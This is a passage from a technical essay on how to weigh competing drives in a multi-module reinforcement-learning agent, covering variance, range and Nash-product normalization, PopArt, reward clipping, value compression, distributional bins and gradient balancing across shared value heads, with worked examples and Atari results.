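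Karni and Weymark offer probably the best defense of the rule, which is that its unit has a meaning in terms of choices. Module 1's value of 0.05 for B means that B is as good for it as a gamble with a 5% chance of A and a 95% chance of D. The strength of a preference is then how much the probability of the best outcome would have to change to offset it. They add an impartiality axiom, which requires society to be indifferent between two gambles when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. Together with Harsanyi's assumptions, this yields relative utilitarianism. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that comparing strengths across people this way is an ethical judgment, and that it treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't.

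That judgment is easier to accept for citizens than for drives. In Humphrys's house robot, range normalization would give the gap between the best and worst outcomes for staying by a wall the same weight as the gap for putting out fires.

### Equal spread

Variance normalization comes from work on moral uncertainty, where someone must act while giving some credence to each of several moral theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, look for a rule that gives theories with equal credence an "equal say". They argue against range normalization with the example of Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family.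 Under range normalization, a lie is as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in the first theory is only 0.000001%. This happens because the first theory puts every option at one end of its range or the other, while the second puts nearly all everyday options close together in the middle.

One of their two positive arguments for equalizing variance is geometric. A module's values for n actions are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Modules that value all actions equally lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on the choice. The ordinary distance from a module's point to that line is proportional to the standard deviation of its values, so modules with equal variances are equally far from the line. If distance is measured by the largest single deviation, it is proportional to the range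 instead, so the argument depends on the choice of distance.

The other argument for equalizing variance uses the idea of voting power. If a module is added with a tiny weight to an agent whose other values are unknown, the chance that it flips the agent's choice between two actions is proportional to the gap between the module's values for them. A flip gains the module an amount equal to that gap, so its expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. The squared gaps over all pairs of actions add up to a multiple of the variance, so equalizing the variance gives every module the same expected gain from the same tiny weight. Equalizing only the chance of a flip would mean equalizing the average absolute gap instead.

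Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance is the best statistic because both arguments support it. Armstrong, who worked with them on the question, reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search produced no clear winner. The published article also raises the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and that some theories may have more at stake than others. This objection is stronger for drives, because a designer who knows that fires matter more than dust has no reason to start by giving both drives equal influence, whereas someone unsure which moral theory is true has a reason to be neutral between them.

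### Equal proportional gains

The Nash product treats a 10% increase in one module's gain as equal to a 10% increase in another's. Multiplying a module's values by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the order unchanged, so no normalizing statistic is necessary. John Nash derived the rule in 1950 to solve a bargaining problem. He assumed that the outcome cannot be improved for everyone, that it treats symmetric parties alike, and that it doesn't depend on the units or zero points of the utilities. His version of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the choice stay the same when options that were not chosen are removed, provided the default stays fixed. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives*, notes that economists have long criticized this axiom and proves that a weaker version, together with standard axioms, still leads to a weighted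 product of normalized utilities.

The best argument for the product is that it ignores scale and protects modules from getting nothing. Any action that leaves a module at its default scores zero, which is why A loses in the example. Nash's theory also allows gambles, and the best gamble chooses A about 47% of the time and B otherwise. The modules' average gains are then 0.50 and 0.53, and their product is 0.26, well above B's 0.05. This gamble also maximizes a weighted sum of the gains in which each module's weight is 1 divided by its average gain. The weights are 2 and 1.9, and A and B tie at 2.0. These weights depend on all the modules jointly, whereas range and variance normalization compute each module's weight from its own values.

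An agent that strictly prefers a gamble to both of its outcomes violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the Nash product doesn't have the form that Harsanyi's theorem requires.

The result also depends heavily on the default. If module 2's default is −0.1 instead of 0, A beats B by 0.1 to 0.055. In the earlier bunny example, the food module's values for north, east and south were 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2, and the wolf module's were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. With defaults of 0, the product favors east. If the default is instead to stand still, it is worth 0 to the food module but −10 to the wolf module, because the wolf is close. The products become 10.2, 7.4 and 2.1, and the bunny goes north, past the wolf. In the wolf module, every move is so much better than standing still that the differences between moves barely affect the products.

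### Actions that nobody takes

Under range normalization, removing D did not change the agent's choice, but adding a different useless action can. An action E, worth 0 to module 1 and −1 to module 2, doubles module 2's range. This halves module 2's normalized gap between A and B, so the agent switches from B to A. The agent also switches under the Nash product if the default is each module's worst value, but not if the default is fixed.

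Adding a copy of an action can also change the agent's choice under variance normalization. If the agent with all four actions gets a second button that does exactly what A does, the standard deviations become 0.482 and 0.490, and the choice moves from A to B. Range normalization is unaffected. A follow-up post, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, lists indifference to such copies among the axioms for comparing methods. Copies are common in practice. For example, many Atari agents use the same 18 joystick actions for every game, and in most games several of them do the same thing.

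According to Armstrong, every normalization that respects unanimity and isn't a dictatorship depends on irrelevant alternatives, and modules can manipulate all of them by lying about their values. Lying is a concern only if training rewards a module for misreporting its values, as training with Nash voting may. The dependence on irrelevant alternatives, here the actions an agent doesn't use, affects every agent, and a programmer can change the balance between drives by editing the list of actions.

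### Which states the statistic covers

An agent passes through many states, so the designer must also choose whether to compute the statistic separately in each state or once over many states. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these narrow and broad normalization.

Narrow normalization erases differences in urgency. The wolf module valued north, east and south at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 when the wolf was close, and at 0.66, 0.70 and 0.71 when it was far away. Rescaling the values in each state to run from 0 to 1 turns both sets into 0, 0.8 and 1. The food module's values become 1, 0.625 and 0, so the bunny takes the eastern detour in both cases. Without normalization, it would go straight north when the wolf is far away. If the wolf is so distant that the true values are identical, the learned ones may still differ by 0.001 because of estimation error, and narrow normalization stretches this noise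 to the same range as a real danger.

Narrow methods can also produce cycles. With only two actions, every such method gives a module's better action one fixed number and its worse action another, so the choice is a weighted vote. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that the agent can then choose B over A, C over B and A over C in three situations. They prefer broad normalization for this reason and because it lets a module have more at stake in some situations than in others.

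Ecoffet and Lehman used a broad version in a learning agent. They calculate the variance of a module's values across the actions in each state and average it over the states the agent visits. The square root of that average is the module's σ. In the current state, the agent subtracts the mean from each module's values, divides the results by σ and multiplies them by the credence in that module's theory, then takes the action with the largest total. They add ε = 10⁻⁶ to the variance before taking the root, which prevents division by zero for a module whose values never differ between actions. The modules learn by a form of Sarsa, for the reasons Russell and Zimdars gave.

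This version gives rare drives a large weight when they become active. Suppose a robot has two actions, and its dirt module has a gap of 1 between them in every state. The module's σ is 0.5, so its normalized gap is 2. A fire module with a gap of 1 in 1% of states and no gap elsewhere has a σ of 0.05, so its normalized gap during a fire is 20. A designer may want this for fires, but a module for greeting rare guests would get the same boost. Dividing by the range over all states can make a module too weak instead. If a module has ordinary gaps of 1 and a value of −100 for one spot the robot almost never enters, its ordinary gaps shrink to about 0.01.

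Noise remains a problem for a module whose action values are nearly equal in every state, such as one for a resource that the current environment lacks. If estimation errors give it a σ of 0.01, the constant ε barely reduces its influence, and the errors count almost as much as real differences in another module's values. A larger ε would suppress them, but because ε is fixed and the values have arbitrary units, it could also remove nearly all the influence of a useful module whose rewards happen to be a thousand times smaller. Normalization was supposed to remove this dependence on scale.

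The statistics also change when the policy changes. Suppose the bunny can live in a meadow or a burrow. The food module's σ is 2.5 in the meadow, where there is food to steer toward, and 0.5 in the burrow. The wolf module's σ is 1 in both places. At the fork between them, the food module values the meadow 1 higher and the wolf module values the burrow 1 higher, so the wolf module's normalized gap is always 1. While the bunny lives in the burrow, the food module's normalized gap is 1/0.5 = 2, so the bunny moves to the meadow. After some time there, the gap falls to 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the bunny moves back. With a slowly updated average, the food module's σ stays near 1 and the bunny keeps alternating, although neither module's rewards have changed. Ecoffet and Lehman show that their algorithm converges if the variances do, and the variances did settle in their small grid worlds.

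Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this by computing the statistic over a probability distribution of the options someone might face, which they don't update with later experience. A designer can do the same by collecting a reference set of states and freezing the statistics. The weights then stay fixed, but the share of reference states that contain a wolf implicitly weights the wolf module. Freezing is harder when a deep network learns from scratch because its values grow throughout training, so methods such as PopArt have to track them. PopArt does this by keeping running statistics of the network's learning targets.

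### Humphrys's objection and explicit weights

Humphrys suggested scaling by the standard deviation in one chapter of his thesis and dismissed it in a later one. He measured a module's strength by the gap between the value of its preferred action and the value of the action the robot takes instead. If the designer multiplies the module's rewards by c, both this gap and σ grow by a factor of c:

$$\frac{c\,Q(a^*) - c\,Q(a)}{c\,\sigma} = \frac{Q(a^*) - Q(a)}{\sigma}$$

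With scaling, raising the predator penalty from 0.1 to 10 doesn't change the robot's behavior. This prevents the adjustment by reward size that his design relied on. He also observed that scaling still leaves the modules unequal, in proportions that the designer can't adjust.

Those proportions depend on the shape of the values. If a module assigns 1 to one action out of n and 0 to the rest, its normalized gap is n/√(n−1), which is 2.3 for four actions and 10 for a hundred. If it assigns 1 to half the actions and 0 to the rest, the gap is 2 for any number of actions. Under variance normalization, a drive that assigns 1 to only one action therefore gains strength as the designer adds more actions, whatever its importance.

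Normalizing first and then multiplying by explicit weights, as Ecoffet and Lehman do with their credences, restores the designer's ability to strengthen a module. The weight also keeps its effect if someone later rewrites the module with rewards ten times larger. If the normalization statistics are frozen, a weight of wᵢ on normalized values is the same as a weight of wᵢ/σᵢ on the original ones, so every balance that Humphrys could reach by adjusting reward sizes is still available.

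The effect of a weight still depends on the statistic used to normalize, however. In the four-action example, variance normalization picks B once module 2's weight exceeds 1.11 times module 1's. Without D, the threshold is 0.97. If module 2's weight is 1.05 times module 1's, the agent takes A when D is available and B when it isn't. The vacuuming robot's owner can't express a rate of 2,000 joules per square meter in normalized weights without knowing both standard deviations, and would have to recompute the weights whenever either one changed. In moral uncertainty, credences provide a starting point for the weights, but a drive has no probability of being true, so the designer has to get its weight from somewhere else.

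## Adaptive target normalization in deep reinforcement learning

PopArt helps a neural network learn values whose scale is unknown in advance, then converts the network's outputs back to their original units. An agent with several drives could choose its actions using either the normalized or the original values, and the two can favor different actions.

### Why the scale of the targets matters

A table stores the values 0.001 and 1,000 equally easily, but a network learns a value by taking many small steps toward a target, such as the new estimate in Q-learning. Larger errors cause larger steps. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt et al., 2016) shows that when a network trains on squared errors, the steps in its last layer grow in proportion to the targets, but the steps in the layers below grow with the square of the targets. The lower layers receive the error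 multiplied by the last layer's weights, and both grow with the targets. If one game's values are 1,000 times larger than another's, the lower layers receive updates about a million times larger, and no single step size suits both games.

The scale also changes during training, because a better policy collects more reward. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, tracked the average target in each Atari game their agent was learning. In *Crazy Climber* it grew by orders of magnitude during training and passed 2,500, while in *Bowling* it never rose above 15.

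Very small rewards can also stop a network from learning. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *ANS*, trained simulated robots with networks made of rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every input receives no learning signal and may never recover. Halving the rewards put more units in this state, and one algorithm failed to learn a good walking policy. Lowering the learning rate had the opposite effect, so shrinking rewards is not equivalent to lowering the learning rate. Multiplying rewards by 5 or 10 usually did no harm and sometimes helped.

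### What clipping does to priorities

The first widely used fix was reward clipping. The 2015 deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned many Atari games with the same settings, treated every reward above 1 as 1 and every reward below −1 as −1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet is worth far less, but after clipping both are worth 1. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen et al., 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, in which any policy that hits at least one pin is optimal under clipped rewards.

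Clipping rewards makes an agent maximize how often it earns rewards instead of how much it earns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists this among the ways reward scaling can fail, since a policy that is sensible for the clipped rewards can be poor for the true ones.

For an agent with several drives, clipping also changes how much each drive counts relative to the others. If the bunny gets 1 point for a meal and −1,000 for a wolf attack, clipping reduces the attack to −1, so a single meal offsets it. Clipping doesn't make all drives equal, though, because it leaves small rewards unchanged, and a reward of 0.001 still counts a thousandth as much as a reward of 1. Hessel and colleagues add that frequent rewards produce larger returns than rare ones even after clipping, so some tasks still dominate training.

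### PopArt step by step

PopArt stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The layers below the last one turn a state s into features f(s). The last layer turns these into a normalized value n(s), and a scale σ and shift μ convert that into the original units:

$$n(s) = w \cdot f(s) + b, \qquad v(s) = \sigma\, n(s) + \mu$$

When a new target Y arrives, the algorithm does three things.

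1. It updates μ, the running mean of the targets, and ν, the running mean of their squares, and computes the new σ from them. The constant β sets how quickly the statistics change.

$$\mu' = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta Y, \qquad \nu' = (1-\beta)\nu + \beta Y^2, \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{\nu' - \mu'^2}$$

2. It corrects the last layer so that the outputs in original units stay the same.

$$w' = \frac{\sigma w}{\sigma'}, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

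3. It trains the network toward the normalized target, (Y − μ′)/σ′.

The correction leaves the network's output unchanged because σ′(w′f + b′) + μ′ = σwf + σb + μ − μ′ + μ′ = σ(wf + b) + μ. For example, suppose a network with one feature has μ = 10, σ = 20, w = 2.1 and b = −0.1, and receives a target of 105 with β = 0.2. The new mean is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 105 = 29. The old ν was 10² + 20² = 500, so the new ν is 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 105² = 2,605, and the new σ is √(2,605 − 29²) = 42.

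| | Before | After, with the correction | After, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 10 | 29 | 29 |
| σ | 20 | 42 | 42 |
| w | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| b | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Value of a state with f = 0.5 | 29 | 29 | 68.9 |
| Value of a state with f = 1 | 50 | 50 | 113 |

Without the correction, one surprising target would more than double the values of states that had nothing to do with it.

The network now trains toward (105 − 29)/42 ≈ 1.8, whereas the normalized target under the old statistics would have been 4.75. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the absolute value of a normalized target never exceeds √((1−β)/β). This limit is 2 in the example and about 100 with β = 0.0001, so the designer can bound the effect of a huge reward without knowing how large it will be.

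"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" tested the last-layer correction on a network that had to convert binary numbers of up to 1,023 into ordinary ones. Every thousandth example was 65,535. Plain training needed a small step size to remain stable during these spikes, so it learned slowly between them. Normalizing the targets without correcting the last layer allowed a step size ten times larger, but each spike disturbed the network's answers for the smaller numbers. With the correction, the network handled both the spikes and the smaller numbers.

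PopArt with ordinary gradient descent provably produces exactly the same outputs as an unnormalized network whose lower-layer updates are divided by σ², where σ is the scale used to normalize the targets. The method therefore changes how fast the lower layers learn, while the outputs still estimate the same quantities in the same units.

### Atari without clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to train Atari agents on the original rewards. They measured the size of the gradients (the signals that change the weights) in Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 games. Across 95% of the games, the typical gradient size varied by more than six orders of magnitude with the original rewards, almost four with clipped rewards, and less than two with PopArt.

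They then trained one agent per game for 200 million frames, and compared clipped rewards with PopArt on unclipped ones. PopArt did at least as well in 32 of the 57 games. Measured as a percentage of the difference between human and random play, the median improvement was 0.4 points and the average was 34. Individual games changed enormously in both directions:

| Game | Random play | Clipped rewards | PopArt, unclipped |
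|---|---|---|---|
| *Centipede* | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| *Gopher* | 258 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 307 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| *Bowling* | 23 | 68 | 102 |
| *Video Pinball* | 16,257 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| *Battle Zone* | 2,360 | 31,700 | 8,220 |
| *Time Pilot* | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| *Star Gunner* | 664 | 60,142 | 589 |
| *Wizard of Wor* | 564 | 7,492 | 483 |

Some of these changes occur because PopArt preserves differences in reward size that clipping removes. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts, which the clipped agent valued no more than pellets. In *Time Pilot*, the PopArt agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly because destroying it brought many points at once and led to the next level. The clipped agent shot at everything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which limited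 both agents to planning about a dozen seconds ahead. Clipped rewards happened to work better with such a short horizon.

The PopArt agents scored below random play on *Star Gunner* and *Wizard of Wor*. They probably failed to learn these games at all, so restored priorities are unlikely to explain the low scores.

### One policy for 57 games

Hessel and colleagues extended PopArt to a single agent that learned all 57 games at once. They built on IMPALA, an actor-critic agent whose network outputs a policy and a value estimate. Training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, so a game with large returns, and therefore large advantages, would dominate updates to the weights the games share.

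Their version gives each game i its own value head, with its own μᵢ and σᵢ. If G is the return that followed an action, the policy update uses

$$\frac{G - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(s) = \frac{G - v_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary advantage divided by the game's σ. The value heads are used only during training. The policy alone chooses the actions, and it must identify the game from the screen.

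With clipped rewards, PopArt raised the agent's median score from 59.7% of human performance to 110.7%. With unclipped rewards, the median was 107.0% with PopArt and 0.3% without it, because the unnormalized agent learned almost nothing in at least half of the games. Giving each game its own value head without normalizing did slightly worse than the original agent, so the gain came from the rescaling. On 30 tasks in 3D worlds, PopArt raised the average score on the test version from 58.4% to 72.8%.

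Dividing by σᵢ doesn't change which action is best within a game, but it changes how strongly each game shapes the shared network. It also changes the balance between reward and the entropy bonus, a small reward many actor-critic agents receive for keeping their behavior random enough to explore.

### PopArt at three reward scales

Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested PopArt on Catch, a game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Luo multiplied the game's rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and trained the actor-critic algorithm A2C with and without PopArt, running each combination 12 times. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 is perfect.

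| Reward scale | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt rescued the agent when the rewards were a thousand times too large but not when they were a thousand times too small. A likely reason is the entropy bonus's fixed coefficient of 0.01. If this version normalized the value targets but not the advantages, as the original PopArt does, advantages of around 0.001 would be too small to outweigh the bonus. Hessel and colleagues divide the advantages by σ, which should reduce this problem, but only up to a limit, because they keep σ from falling below 0.0001 to prevent numerical problems when a game gives almost no reward.

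### Compressing values instead of tracking them

Other methods shrink large values with a fixed function and need no running statistics. Pohlen and colleagues used a function close to a square root:

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + 0.01\,z$$

The network learns h(Q) instead of Q, so a value of 1,000 becomes about 41. To compute a target, the algorithm converts the next state's value back to its original units with the inverse function, discounts it, adds the reward and applies h to the total. Pohlen and colleagues' agent beat the average human in 40 of 42 Atari games with the same settings for every game, although it also learned from human demonstrations and used a longer horizon than earlier agents. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this kind of compression became the most common way to train on unclipped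 Atari rewards, and later agents such as *Agent57* (2020) used it instead of PopArt.

Pohlen and colleagues prove that the compression preserves the best policy in a deterministic world, where each action has one possible outcome. The guarantee doesn't extend to random outcomes, because the network then learns the average of the compressed values. Suppose one action gives 40 points for certain, and another gives 100 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The second action is worth 50 points on average, but h(100) is about 10.05, half of that is 5.02, and converting 5.02 back gives only about 32. The compression therefore makes the agent risk-averse, and it takes the certain 40 points.

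Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use a logarithm that also works for negative numbers:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

Symlog turns 1,000 into 6.9 and leaves numbers close to zero almost unchanged. Training a network to predict symlog values by squared error would make its estimate even more conservative in the example. The average of symlog(0) and symlog(100) is 2.31, which converts back to only 9.

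Rewards and returns often involve chance, so Hafner and colleagues have the network predict probabilities for a fixed set of values, or bins, with increasingly wide gaps between them. If the target is 5 and the nearest bins are 1.72 and 6.39, the training target puts about 30% of the probability on the lower bin and 70% on the upper one, since 0.3 × 1.72 + 0.7 × 6.39 ≈ 5. The network's prediction is the average of the bin values, weighted by its probabilities. Training changes each output in proportion to the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, which is at most 1, so a target of a million doesn't cause a larger step than a target of 1. The average is in the original units, so a gamble that returns 50 on average is still valued at 50.

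The table applies each method to this choice, assuming that the network learns its targets perfectly.

| Method | Certain 40 | Half a chance of 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 40 | 50 | Gamble |
| Clipping to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Certain 40 |
| PopArt | 40 | 50 | Gamble |
| Square-root compression | 40 | 32 | Certain 40 |
| Symlog with squared error | 40 | 9 | Certain 40 |
| Bins in original units | 40 | 50 | Gamble |

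Hafner and colleagues object to running statistics because these keep changing the network's targets during training, but they still use one for the policy. Their agent, Dreamer, divides advantages by S, a slowly updated measure of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, or by 1 if S is smaller. With this scaling, the same entropy bonus can work across tasks with very different rewards. The lower limit of 1 avoids magnifying noise when rewards are rare, but it also prevents Dreamer from enlarging very small rewards.

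Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks with one configuration, including collecting diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*. Hafner and colleagues removed its components one at a time on 14 tasks and found that return normalization and the bins both helped on average, though each mattered in only some of the tasks.

### Agents from 2025 and 2026

Many recent agents predict probabilities over bins instead of single numbers. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reported that value networks performed better this way, mainly because the method copes better with noisy and changing targets. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) combines bins with large networks that normalize their internal signals, and describes the combination as crucial for learning many tasks at once. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026), which trains simulated humanoids on many tasks, uses bins for both rewards and values and drops reward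 normalization.

Other methods combine bins with a running statistic. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) uses Dreamer's bins and percentiles. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a fixed range of bins and rescales the rewards to fit, using the running variance and maximum of the returns. Rescaling the rewards affects both the policy and the value network, whereas the earlier return-based scaling rescaled only the value network's loss. *Hyperspherical Normalization* doesn't subtract the average reward, because a constant shift can change the best policy when episodes end. For instance, a reward of −0.1 per step gives the agent an incentive to finish early, which subtracting the average could remove. PopArt subtracts a mean from the targets instead of the rewards, and adds it back to the output.

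Normalization can also hurt. *K-Score* (2026) argues that dividing by running statistics works poorly when the policy keeps changing the reward distribution, and instead uses a filter to estimate the underlying signal from noisy returns. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains agents to seek empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence what happens next. It compares full reward normalization, no normalization, and a gradual change between the two. The choice made little difference in continuous control tasks, but in Craftax-Classic, a game about gathering resources and surviving, normalizing throughout training significantly lowered the agent's learned estimate of its empowerment.

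Luo's study also measured the range of reward scales that Disco103, a recent learning rule found by automated search, can handle. Its value head has 601 bins on a square-root scale. On Catch, the rule scored at least 0.8 at every scale from 0.001 to 1,000. Disco103 also has a memory that carries information from one update to the next, and when Luo reset this memory after every update, the range shrank to between 1 and 1,000. The bins alone thus handled large rewards well and small ones poorly, as PopArt did. The range also depends on the game. When rewards were 10 or 100 times smaller, Disco103 kept only 15–17% of its normal score in a small version of *Freeway* but all of it in a small version of *Breakout*.

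### Normalizing for learning and normalizing for choice

With a single value head, an agent can choose actions using either the normalized values n or the original values v = σn + μ. Both rank the actions in the same order because σ is positive. An agent that learns 57 games has a separate μ and σ for each, but it plays one game at a time, so it never has to add a *Bowling* value to a *Crazy Climber* value.

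Drives that compete for the same action need a common scale. Suppose the bunny's food and wolf modules are two PopArt heads on one network, with μ = 4 and σ = 2 for the food head and μ = −30 and σ = 20 for the wolf head.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Food, original units | 6 | 4 |
| Wolf, original units | −40 | −30 |
| Sum in original units | −34 | **−26** |
| Food, normalized | 1 | 0 |
| Wolf, normalized | −0.5 | 0 |
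| Sum of normalized values | **0.5** | 0 |

If the agent adds the values in their original units, it goes south, away from the wolf. It would do the same without PopArt if it had learned the same values, so the reward scales still set the priorities. The choice flips to north if the designer divides the wolf rewards by more than five, the same threshold as for two separate tables with these values. PopArt makes it easier for the shared network to learn both heads accurately, but it does not correct badly chosen reward scales.

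If the agent adds the normalized values, it goes north, past the wolf. Adding normalized values brings the two drives' influence closer together, whether or not the designer wanted that. Humphrys's objection to scaling applies here too, because once the normalization statistics have adjusted to larger wolf rewards, those rewards no longer make the wolf module stronger.

PopArt doesn't give modules exactly equal influence, because its σ measures how much the targets vary over all the states the agent visits, including variation that no action can affect. Suppose wolves hunt at night, and the wolf module's values are around −10 by day and −50 at night whatever the bunny does. This alone gives σ = 20 and halves the influence of a module that would otherwise have σ = 10. Ecoffet and Lehman's variance normalization avoids this because it measures only the differences between actions in the same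 state.

Normalization can also change an actor-critic agent's priorities, even if the agent never adds the drives' values. Suppose going north has an advantage of +2 for food and −10 for the wolf. A policy trained on the sum of these advantages, −8, makes north less likely. If the policy reuses the multi-task update, which divides each drive's advantage by its own σ (here 2 for food and 20 for the wolf), the sum is 2/2 − 10/20 = +0.5, and north becomes more likely. In multi-task Atari, this division only balances how much each game contributes to the shared weights, but here it reverses the agent's preference between two actions in the same state. Dividing the total by one number, as Dreamer does, would keep the ratio between the drives.

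Compressed values cause a different distortion if an agent adds them without converting them back. Suppose one action would raise one module's value from 900 to 1,000, and an alternative would raise another module's value from 1 to 2. On the symlog scale, the first gain is 0.11 and the second is 0.41, so the agent prefers the alternative. No fixed weight can correct this distortion, because it depends on each module's current value, but converting the values back to their original units before adding them avoids it.

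A designer can therefore normalize each head for learning and choose actions with the original values multiplied by explicit weights:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\,\big(\sigma_i\, n_i(s,a) + \mu_i\big)$$

If the original units are arbitrary, each weight can include a factor of 1/σᵢ, using a frozen copy of σᵢ instead of the running value that PopArt uses for learning. If a drive's targets grow as they did in *Crazy Climber*, σᵢ might rise from 10 to 1,000 during training. With the running value, an event worth 100 points would count as 10 units early in training and 0.1 at the end.

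## Gradient imbalance and loss balancing in shared networks

PopArt keeps a drive with large values from dominating a network that several value heads share. Without a correction like this, the drive can dominate the network long before the agent compares any actions.

### How one head takes over

Suppose the bunny's food and wolf heads share a network body whose output is a single feature f. Each head multiplies f by its own weight wᵢ to predict a value, and training reduces half the squared error between the prediction and a target Yᵢ. The gradient that head i sends back to the feature is

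$$(w_i f - Y_i)\,w_i$$

The table shows the sizes of these quantities, ignoring signs, when f is 0.5 and the wolf target is 100 times the food target.

| | Food head | Wolf head | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight at the start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Error at the start | 0.95 | 99.95 | 105 |
| Gradient at the start | 0.095 | 10 | 105 |
| Weight later | 1.8 | 180 | 100 |
| Error later | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
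| Gradient later | 0.18 | 1,800 | 10,000 |

At the start, only the errors differ. Later, the wolf head's weight has also grown, which produces the squared effect that van Hasselt and colleagues described. Both heads are then 10% off, but almost all of the change in the body goes toward reducing the wolf head's error, even if this makes the food head worse.

*GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) isolated this effect with two prediction tasks that were statistically identical except that one had outputs 100 times larger. When the two losses were simply added, the task with larger outputs kept the other from learning.

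Policies trained without value heads have a similar problem. *GoLongRL* (2026), which trains language models on several kinds of task at once, derives that a task's gradient grows with the variance of its rewards among answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to a task's rewards therefore doesn't increase its gradient, but spreading the rewards out does.

### What Adam fixes

Most deep learning agents use Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size. If a designer multiplies a network's only loss by 1,000, the gradients and the divisor both grow 1,000-fold, and the steps stay almost the same.

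With two heads, Adam uses only the sum of their gradients on each shared parameter. Suppose the food head's gradient is steadily 1 and the wolf head's is −100. Adam divides the total, −99, by about 99, so the step has an ordinary size but follows the wolf head's gradient, and the food head's share of it is 1%. If the wolf head's gradient grows tenfold, the step stays the same size and the food head's share falls to 0.1%. Adam does correct the scale for each head's own weights, because they receive only that head's gradient. The food head can therefore keep learning at a normal speed, but from features that the wolf head has shaped.

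*Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) measured how well Adam corrects for differences in loss scale on 12 Atari games. Losses above about 1 led to updates of roughly the same size. Smaller losses led to smaller updates because Adam adds a constant to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. With an optimizer that doesn't rescale updates, the agent played little better than at random.

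### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues' own remedy divides each head's error by a fixed property of its rewards. The error here is the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, and its scale is

$$\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}[R] + \operatorname{Var}[\gamma]\;\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

where R is the reward on each step and G is the return. The discount factor has a variance because the formula counts it as 0 on the last step of an episode, when no future remains.

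The formula approximates the variance of the errors early in training. The error equals R + γ(V′ − V) − (1−γ)V, where V is the old state's value and V′ is the new state's value. Schaul and colleagues treat the three terms as independent, so their variances add. They then replace values with returns, which have a similar scale early on, and drop the terms that are usually small.

The second term matters when rewards are constant. If an agent earns 1 on every step of an undiscounted 100-step episode, the rewards have no variance, but the value still falls from 100 to 1. Var[γ] is 0.0099 and the average squared return is about 3,384, so σ is about 5.8. In a world that never ends, like the bunny's, Var[γ] is 0 and σ is just the standard deviation of the rewards. With the bunny's usual rewards, a meal every 20 steps gives the food head a σ of 0.24, and a wolf attack every 100 steps gives the wolf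 head a σ of 0.11, so dividing by σ strengthens the learning signal for the rarer event.

Schaul and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games. For an agent with one value head, it made no meaningful difference, probably because of the Adam optimizer. They then gave the agent ten heads, one for each combination of five discount factors from 0 to 1 and either clipped or original rewards. Without scaling, the heads' losses typically differed by a factor of about 100 across discount factors, and by even more between clipped and original rewards. The ten-head agent did about as well as the one-head agent when its losses weren't scaled, and much better when they were. Each game had only one run, but the gain held for the mean, the median and a mean that capped each game at human level.

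In this experiment, a separate program chose one head to control each episode, based on each head's past scores. The agent never added or compared the heads' values to choose an action, so the gain must have come from better learning. The scaled agent's value estimates were more accurate for all the heads, with the largest improvements for short horizons.

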